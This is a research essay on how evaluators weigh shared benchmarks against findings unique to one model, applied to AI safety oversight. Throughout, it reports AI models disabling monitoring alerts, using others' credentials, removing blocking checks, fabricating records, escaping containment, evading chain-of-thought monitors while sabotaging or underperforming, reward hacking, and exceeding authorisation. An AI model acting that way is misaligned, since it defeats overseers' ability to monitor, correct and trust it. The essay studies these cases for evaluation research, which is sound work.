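Ratings based on many measures can also have problems unrelated to which measures evaluators prefer. Frank Moers reported in 2005 that using several objective measures and using subjective measures were each associated with ratings that were more lenient and more compressed, meaning closer together. Both patterns make it harder to decide whom to promote, and Moers warned that they could weaken future incentives.

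Ratings would be somewhat compressed even without bias. The average of n uncorrelated measures that vary equally has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single measure, so averaging sixteen of them would give ratings with a quarter of the spread. A company that wants larger differences in bonuses could rescale the ratings, but this would not help if evaluators had compressed them to avoid awkward conversations, because those ratings have lost information about who did better.

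### Pay plans that leave non-financial measures out

In many firms, the pay plan itself may favour financial measures. Albertsen and Lueg (2014), in *The balanced scorecard's missing link to compensation*, reviewed 117 empirical studies of the scorecard published between 1992 and 2012. Only 30 dealt with pay, and only six of those reported that the organisations linked pay to every category of their scorecard, not just the financial one. An evaluator who correctly applied a purely financial bonus plan would appear, in the pay data, to ignore the non-financial measures. Nearly half of the 30 studies covered small and medium-sized firms, so the review is a weaker guide to large companies with many divisions, where unique measures matter most.

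Firms sometimes choose to tie pay only to financial results. Albertsen and Lueg quote Kaplan and Norton's view that companies must eventually connect pay to the scorecard. In an interview that Meyer quotes, Kaplan says firms should hold off on this at first, perhaps for as long as a year, until they are confident they have the right measures and reliable data. Gibbons and Kaplan also describe using the scorecard for informal management, where executives rely on discretion and judgement rather than rules or formulas. On that view, a bank that stops using a scorecard for bonuses could still use it to run its branches.

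*Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall) found that firms that made more use of a broad set of measures, particularly non-financial ones, had higher stock returns than firms with similar strategies. This doesn't show that the measures caused the returns, since prosperous firms can better afford to collect them. The study also found little support for the idea that firms do better when their measures are aligned with their strategy, which fits poorly with Kaplan and Norton's case for unique measures.

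More recent field studies have examined other questions about supervisors' discretion, such as whether they use it to reward managers whose targets were unusually hard. No field study seems to sort measures by whether other units share them. Researchers could do this at a company where a second division starts to report a measure that only one had reported before. The measure stays the same for the first division, but it is now common. If it then has more influence on the first manager's rating, commonness is a likely cause, unless head office spread the measure because it had come to think it more important.

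## Which AI safety measures are common to all models, and which are unique to one?

People who judge the safety of AI models also use both common and unique measures. Common measures include benchmarks that outside organisations run on models from many developers. Unique measures are findings about one model, such as an audit result, an incident during the developer's own use, or a drop in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Developers run many tests only on their own models, so much of the evidence is common when comparing models from one developer but unique when comparing models from different developers.

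### What a judge can read

The main document about a new model is its system card, where the developer publishes test results and safety findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers how the model handles harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it, gives health advice and obeys restrictions. Most results compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, particularly its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and amended it three times that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

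Anthropic also judges new models against its own. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Someone choosing between Opus 5 and Astra can learn little from either company's comparison.

The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies by grading them on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The edition came out in July and was still the latest on the institute's website in early December.

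Seven independent experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

The domains count equally, although some have more indicators than others. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and outsiders can't estimate those weights because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The last column shows how much each indicator would count if reviewers had weighted the indicators in each domain equally.

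| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Share of overall grade per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | 1.7% |

Four of the nine indicators of current harms are shared safety benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety. Together they would make up about 7% of the overall grade. Most of the other indicators concern the company, including its safety plans, its whistleblowing policy and its position on regulation. The index therefore mostly measures developers, so a company's grade is weak evidence about any one of its models.

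Specialist testers fill part of this gap. In late 2026, Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete on their own.

### Sorting the evidence

| Evidence | Models with a comparable result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety benchmark | Models from many developers | Common |
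| Gray Swan's tracker | Models from many developers | Common |
| METR's time estimates | Models from several developers | Common |
| OpenAI's test of whether a model respects warnings | OpenAI's models | Common among OpenAI's models, unique beside a rival's |
| OpenAI's checks on how far it can monitor a model's reasoning | OpenAI's models | Common among OpenAI's models, unique beside a rival's |
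| An agent that switched off security alerts | One OpenAI agent | Unique |

The incident in the last row is the clearest case of a unique measure. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that a user told not to send messages on Slack. The agent treated the order as also covering its monitoring notifications and disabled them. OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user.

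The monitoring row is harder to classify as common or unique. Models such as Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. This could count as a unique finding about Astra, but it is also a comparison of two models on the same checks.

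A measure can also be common in name only. Every company in the AI Safety Index has an entry under "major safety incidents", but the entries describe different events. The index includes whether each company tests for dangerous capabilities, and each company runs its own tests. A reviewer who compares two companies' grades for risk assessment is therefore comparing judgements based on different evidence.

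### When a finding becomes a test

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, in The Free Press Journal, recounts that two OpenAI models escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then based a test on the incident, using the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI hid a second text in the equipment that ran the test. A well-behaved model should leave the second text alone, however often it fails at the assigned problem.

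At its maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. (OpenAI's launch announcement gives Sol's rate as 48%, without mentioning the effort setting.)

The test turns a one-off event into a measure OpenAI can use to compare each new model with the last, but it leaves out much of what happened. OpenAI cautions that the test involves only two decoys in unusually difficult challenges and gives limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI wrote a separate test for the way agents communicated during the incident, using a simulated message board that encouraged the model to misbehave. Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

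A rival's model has no score on either test unless OpenAI shares the test. But another kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, is already a common measure because Gray Swan's tracker includes it. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%.

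Tests also stop being useful when models' scores on them no longer differ much. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because its recent models scored almost perfectly on them. Sol and Astra both score 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, a test of health advice, so that result doesn't show which is better. Meyer described the same loss of variance in measures that companies use for a long time.

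### Which kind is more diagnostic?

A measure is diagnostic if safe and unsafe models tend to get different results on it. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and a nearly saturated benchmark passes 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones. A model that passes still has a 19% chance of being unsafe. A failure would raise the chance to 56%, but fewer than 2% of models would fail. Suppose also that a close audit finds nothing wrong with 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. A model with a clean audit has a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the audit is much more useful. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones, because that would require knowing which models are unsafe.

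Unique findings can also change how we should read other results. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The flags came from judging the models' chains of thought. If Astra's reasoning were half as likely as Sol's to reveal misbehaviour when it occurred, Astra's true rate would be 0.47/0.5, or 94%, of Sol's, a reduction of about 6% rather than 53%.

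There is no evidence that the true figure is a half, and other tests suggest a real improvement. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplaces for outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases, and Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. The news site Forkast reports that Astra is easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone. Still, a reader who saw only the number of flags would be more confident than the evidence allows.

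Unique evidence is limited by how hard the developer looks and how much it publishes. Suppose again that one model in five is unsafe, and that safe models never cause incidents. If a company's monitoring would catch 80% of unsafe models, a clean record lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 5%. If the monitoring would catch only 10%, a clean record lowers the chance to 18%. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

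Common measures are therefore better for comparing developers. A company that never audits its models can't hide a poor score on Gray Swan's tracker, and a range from 0.8% to 62.8% is too wide to dismiss as noise. Unique findings are probably more informative about how a particular model will behave in use, especially if the shared tests no longer measure what they used to.

### Models that recognise a test

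A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the two for six models at OpenAI. In the test, a model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message and should respect the warning rather than look for a way around it. The examples of ordinary use are similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

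All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is watching. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

A model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the aim, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test measured resistance to prompt injection, presumably because a model that suspects a planted instruction will ignore the warning. In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were being evaluated. This alone made no significant difference, but naming the correct aim and naming a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

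This complicates the comparison between Astra and Sol, because OpenAI used the same test in Astra's system card. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. Suppose one model identifies the test's aim 80% of the time and another 30%, and both otherwise mistake the test for a prompt-injection test. With the success rates above, they would score about 54% and 34%, even if they would behave identically in real use. That gap of nearly 20 points is smaller than the 45 points between Sol and Astra, so guessing the aim probably can't explain the whole improvement. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

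In another test, a model cheated less when it was told that it was in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same explanation hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, because the explanation hinted at the test's aim as well as its existence.

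peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one task. On peralice's wider set of decoy tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated too, and peralice thinks the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. In Gray Swan's tracker, both have a reward-hacking rate of 4.1%. Two shared measures of roughly the same behaviour therefore disagree about both the level and the ranking.

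The problem grows as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks and discusses how test awareness affects those tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The meaning of a test's scores can therefore change even when the test stays the same.

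### How METR scored a model that cheats

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It measures capability, but people use it to judge safety because a more capable model could do more damage.

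In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
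| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. Leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the matter remained unsettled. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

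The choice of rule also affects how Sol ranks against its rivals. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. If the cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. A table that listed only "11.3 hours" would not show that the figure depends on this choice.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so common measures still helped. But it learned more about Sol's character from the cheating and from incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

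METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such obvious misbehaviour. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a bad finding can be a sign that the developer's monitoring works, which makes unique evidence harder to interpret than a score. The public also has few ways to check METR's account, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

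### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release because of its own findings. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises the Journal's report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle.

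However, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She described safety as a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up too easily.

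The decisive measures would be unique in a comparison of OpenAI with its rivals, but they were common in the comparison OpenAI was making, between the model and GPT-6 Astra. The case therefore shows that evidence absent from any cross-company scorecard can outweigh better performance elsewhere, but not that OpenAI's staff gave a unique measure its full weight. The Free Press Journal notes that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. OpenAI was also under scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made it more cautious.

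The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. GPT-6.2 Astra's reward-hacking rate of 0.8% is the lowest in Gray Swan's tracker, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the problems that stopped GPT-6.1, because a model can complete its tasks legitimately and still exceed its permissions or misreport its work.

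## Would people who oversee AI systems neglect the most telling evidence?

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a few bad results is a single case, so it can't show how overseers usually weigh such evidence. No published experiment seems to test whether people who judge the safety of AI models neglect findings that are available for only one model. In the closest studies, people choose between AI systems that all have results on every measure. Applying the common-measures bias to AI oversight is therefore an analogy. It looks strongest for undramatic findings about a single model and weakest for findings that a written rule covers.

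### Studies of people who choose between AI systems

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose between two investment models, one fair and one biased. They were about 1.4 times as likely to choose the fair model when it returned 50% as when it returned 10%, and about 1.3 times as likely when the two models' returns differed by 10 points rather than 20. People whom the bias hurt chose the fair model at least half the time once it earned as much as the biased one. People whom the bias helped had no such threshold when they invested for themselves. The weight participants gave to the bias therefore depended on whom it harmed, which matters for overseers because a flaw in an AI model mostly harms people other than its overseers.

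*Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection* (2023) asked 33 people to pick a model using three metrics: average result, consistency and worst-case result. In one scenario, two of the metrics favoured the same model, and 31 people chose it. In the other two scenarios, each metric favoured a different model, and the choices split. A few participants said they had relied on agreement between metrics. An overseer who counts metrics like this would give five clean tests more weight than one bad finding, however telling the finding was.

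Interviews suggest that many people who choose models don't know what the scores mean. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. The interviewees struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own use of a model. They also said that raw scores would lead them towards the top-scoring model, even if another did about as well in practice and fitted the city's values better. In response, the researchers designed a leaderboard that turns scores into rating categories.

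Computer scientists aren't necessarily better informed. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), seven of eight researchers brought up benchmark manipulation. One had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab, and participants who found a model that worked tended to keep using it. This differs from the common-measures bias, since someone who never looks at the scores neglects common and unique measures alike.

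*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) has the design closest to what a test of common-measures bias would need. Respondents saw eight pairs of AI hiring systems, all described on the same six attributes, such as who makes the final decision and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects. They chose one system from each pair and rated both. Researchers could adapt this design to test for the bias by reporting some attributes for only one system in each pair.

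### Why the bias might carry over

Overseers who compare AI models face many of the same difficulties as the participants in Lipe and Salterio's study. Gray Swan's tracker alone has 17 benchmarks, one more than the 16 measures on each of the study's scorecards. Overseers also tend to see several models at once, so the benchmarks the models share are easy to compare.

The units are unfamiliar too. Someone who doesn't know what counts as a good rate of reward hacking can still see that 0.8% is lower than 62.8%. But they may also learn that one model can sometimes carry out sabotage undetected, and have no normal rate to compare that with. The Amsterdam interviews suggest that such readers rely on whatever they can rank.

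Time pressure could add to this. Shared results fit in a table that an overseer can scan in a minute, while a finding about one model often takes several paragraphs to explain. If a release is a few days away, an overseer may sensibly read the table first and never get to the paragraphs. But the experiments on rewards and attention showed only weak evidence that people favour common measures to save effort, so time pressure is probably a smaller cause than the lack of a reference point.

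### What neglecting one finding can cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much one finding can matter. Suppose 5% of models of a certain kind have a serious flaw. A model of that kind does well on five shared safety tests, but testers also make one worrying discovery specific to it.

A likelihood ratio measures how telling a result is. It is the probability of the result if the model has the flaw, divided by the probability if it doesn't. If 76% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones pass each shared test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.95, or 0.8, and is mild evidence that the model is sound. If testers would make the worrying discovery in 40% of flawed models and 2% of sound ones, the discovery has a likelihood ratio of 20.

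If the results are independent, the overseer multiplies the prior odds by all the ratios:

odds = (0.05/0.95) × 0.8⁵ × 20 = 0.345

Odds of 0.345 to 1 are a probability of 0.345/1.345, or about 26%. Without the factor of 20, the probability is about 1.7%. An overseer who ignores the finding therefore thinks a serious flaw is a third as likely as before the tests, when it is five times as likely.

Overseers may also give the finding some weight, but too little. Giving it half weight would mean multiplying the odds by the square root of 20, about 4.5, instead of by 20.

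| How the overseer treats the evidence | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Uses none of it | 5% |
| Uses the five shared tests only | 1.7% |
| Also gives the finding half its weight | 7% |
| Also gives the finding its full weight | 26% |

If the rule is to hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of a serious flaw, an overseer who ignores the finding would release this model, and so would one who gives the finding half its weight. An overseer who counts results sees five good ones and one bad one, but on a logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up, the bad one weighs as much as 13 clean tests.

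The five shared tests may also be worth less than they seem, because a model that passes one jailbreak test will often pass another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for evidence with normally distributed errors. If k sources have a correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the five tests provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent tests. The chance of a serious flaw is then roughly 42% with the bad finding and 3.5% without it. Repeated good results from similar tests make a bad finding look less important than it is.

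The finding's likelihood ratio could also be lower than 20, because it depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose a much longer search turns up something equally alarming in 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. The ratio is then only 4, and the chance of a serious flaw is about 6.5%. An overseer may therefore be right to discount a finding because the developer searched for months, but it is a mistake to discount it because the rival model has no matching entry, since that has no bearing on whether this model is flawed.

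### Safeguards that scorecard evaluators lacked

Lipe and Salterio's students had no reason to be alarmed, since every result beat its target. An agent that switches off its security alerts is more like a badly missed target, and participants in Gagne and colleagues' experiment did respond to badly missed targets. Overseers might even give a vivid story too much weight. They are more likely to neglect a dull but important finding, such as evidence that a model's written reasoning has become less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

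Many overseers are experts, and someone who has run hundreds of audits may know whether a finding is unusual, which supplies the reference point that a unique measure lacks. In the scorecard experiments, experience of evaluating staff reduced the bias but knowledge of accounting didn't, so overseers would probably be helped by experience of judging models and seeing how they turned out. Few people have much of this experience, because the models change every few months.

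Written thresholds can spare overseers from having to weigh the evidence themselves. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic committed to notify a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protections than those at a stated level of its safety plan. Some rules go further and let one bad result block a release, however good the average, so nobody has to decide how many clean tests outweigh a failure. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar effect, since the model's strengths elsewhere were not enough for it to be released.

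But a rule can cover only what the people who wrote it thought of. A company with a threshold for cyberattacks will notice when a model crosses it. If testers find something nobody expected, no threshold applies, and the overseer must again weigh it against all the other evidence. Unexpected findings are also the most likely to be unique to one model.

Several reviewers are more likely than one to notice a finding. If each independently has a 30% chance of taking it seriously, the chance that at least one of five does is 83%. But the benefit depends on how the organisation combines their views. If one reviewer in the worked example gives the finding full weight and reports 26%, while the other four ignore it and report 1.7%, their average is 6.5%. That is below the 10% limit, so the organisation releases the model.

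Discussion can prevent this. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate risks alone, then estimate them again, and the researchers combine the second estimates. If the experts talk between rounds, the one who noticed the finding can explain it to the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside assessors who work inside AI companies, suggests that the assessors could publish unresolved disagreements alongside their findings. It also considers an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings, as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment.

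Reviewers can only weigh a finding that reaches them. The 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks scored 12 companies, and all of them got 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could still allow this without promising to. But suppression would mostly remove unique evidence, because shared benchmarks come from outside organisations that can publish them freely.

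### Choosing alignment methods by shared scores

The same question arises when AI agents do safety research and produce more results than people can read. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received its scores. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

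A formula ranked the methods by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each one closed on three to five shared benchmarks. It combined these shares using a geometric mean, which a weak result lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. A method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and 2% on a fourth has an ordinary average of 38% but a geometric mean of 22%. A method that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance on one of three general capability tests.

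The best methods improved scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also beat the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations to provoke misbehaviour. The formula evidently finds methods that work beyond the tests they trained for.

But the formula leaves out evidence about a single method, and two methods with similar scores can differ in important ways. The researchers also ran agents required to propose novel methods. These matched or beat the ordinary agents on the shared benchmarks, but under Petri the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Someone choosing from the leaderboard alone would not have seen this difference.

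Shared scores also become less useful near the top of the list. The best of about 150 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner would score about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above its true value. Once the leaderboard has narrowed the field to a few methods with nearly equal scores, someone choosing among them should rely mainly on other evidence, such as how each method works and what it did to the model.

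The agents supplied some of that evidence. Before each test, the agent had to write a short paper on the method, its reasoning and its training data. A separate AI monitor rejected any method whose code did something materially different from what the paper described. But reading all 1,601 papers at 15 minutes each would take a person about 400 hours, so most people would start from the leaderboard.

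The researchers used a veto for one kind of unique evidence, excluding any attempt found to involve cheating, whatever its score. Another monitor read the full record of each of the 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score. Only one of the 39 had reached the top three on its leaderboard. The veto worked because the researchers knew roughly what cheating would look like and the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

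*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse case, in which automated research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Shared benchmarks can't reveal an error that affects every method in the same way. Anthropic also cautions that evaluations such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a more realistic target. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set raised the model's score in the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. If companies start to rely on such methods, someone will have to weigh a seven-point difference on a shared audit against what they know about how each model was trained.

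### Would language models weigh the evidence better?

A company could use a language model instead of a person to read the evidence. No published experiment seems to have tested how language models weigh common measures against unique ones either, but several have tested how they rate performance and combine evidence.

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. They told it to give the lowest of five ratings to the worst fifth. It gave that rating to only 0.2% of the executives, and to 0.8% when it rated five at once. Human supervisors avoid low ratings in much the same way. A model this lenient might not flag a worrying finding when there is no agreed standard for judging it.

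Ratings of job applications were more accurate. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write applications of five quality levels and then rate them without being told the level. When it rated five at a time, it gave each rating to roughly a fifth of the applications, as instructed. Its average error on a standard scale was also about a third smaller than when it rated one at a time. The test may overstate the model's accuracy, because the same model wrote and rated the applications and so may have applied the same standard of quality both times.

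GPT-5-mini did best when the evidence was a number with a known distribution. Workers in an earlier experiment had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, and supervisors rated them after seeing the result for one page of ten images. The average worker got 42.5% right. GPT-5-mini's ratings closely followed a simple line:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (per cent correct on the page)

GPT-5-mini would rate a worker who got three out of ten right at about 36, between the 30% on the page and the average of 42.5%. This is sensible because a score on one page is partly luck. The model's ratings were almost as accurate as the evidence allowed. Human supervisors gave the page about the same weight on average, but individual supervisors varied a lot, and they rated workers almost 10 points higher when the rating determined a bonus. GPT-5-mini's average error was 9 points smaller than theirs without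 a bonus and 13 points smaller with one.

The supervisors and the model had only one signal for each worker, so the experiment can't show how either would weigh several. GPT-5-mini was more accurate when it compared five applications at once, but a comparison provides a reference point only for qualities that all the applications have. Comparing applications this way could therefore make a model favour common measures.

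Shao and colleagues tested how newer models combine several pieces of evidence. In their task, two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much a source's reports shared the same errors. They told the models this and the accuracy rate, so there was an exact right answer. The table shows how much weight the models gave three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

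| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 2.18 | 0.78 |

The two stronger models were almost exactly right. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight, and Luna stayed too close to its starting probability. In the earlier example, a judge like Haiku would give too much weight to five similar clean tests, and one like Luna would react too weakly to the worrying finding.

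Some models were told to use only one report from each source. When the reports were independent, the two stronger models followed this instruction exactly and became much worse, with a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Luna followed it poorly and improved slightly. Similarly, a company that tells every judge to give unique findings extra weight could worsen the judgement of those that already weigh such findings well.

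Real overseers don't know how reliable each test is, and a language model won't either. Without reliability figures, models react to features that carry no information. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that splitting the same content into separate records increased its effect on six models' answers by 10 to 33 percentage points, and that wrongly merging records reduced it by 9 to 32 points. Giving each shared benchmark its own row in a table could inflate the benchmarks' influence in the same way. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), misleading clinical evidence still moved models towards the wrong diagnosis after they had enough evidence for the right one.

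Language models also react to hints about what to conclude. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes AI judges that kept the same evidence but reinterpreted it to fit a suggestion. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested several such cues. Averaged over twelve tests, the median 2026 model changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models are better at arithmetic with stated reliabilities, but these results give no sign that they are better at ignoring irrelevant cues.

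We also can't reliably learn how a model weighs evidence by asking for its reasons. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models preferred answers labelled as written in 2025 to those labelled as written in 1950, but none of their explanations mentioned the label.

Models have an advantage over people in that researchers can measure precisely how they weigh evidence. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how much each attribute counted in several models' overall judgements. The weights each model gave the attributes were highly repeatable, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but the average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.61. A company could therefore test a model on invented cases, find out whether it neglects unique findings and adjust the weights directly, though it would have to repeat the test for each new model.

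### An experiment on overseers

An experiment could test overseers for this bias directly by showing them pairs of invented AI models and asking how likely each is to have a serious flaw. Participants should include people who assess AI models for a living, because the argument that the bias would not carry over to AI oversight relies on their expertise. They should also include students, so that the results can be compared with the scorecard research.

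The main difficulty is knowing the correct weights. Shao and colleagues' approach solves this because the experimenter creates the evidence, setting how often flawed and sound models pass each test and having a computer draw the results. If the two models' results are independent, one model's score is no evidence about the other, so a result deserves the same weight whether or not the other model has a score on the same test. This removes the legitimate reason to favour common measures, which is that they filter out conditions that affect both models.

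Each pair of models would have eight tests, four common to both models and two unique to each. Every test would be common in some pairs and unique in others, as in Slovic and MacPhillamy's experiments. The experimenter should explain why some results are missing, for instance because the developers run different audits. Otherwise participants might suspect a company of hiding something.

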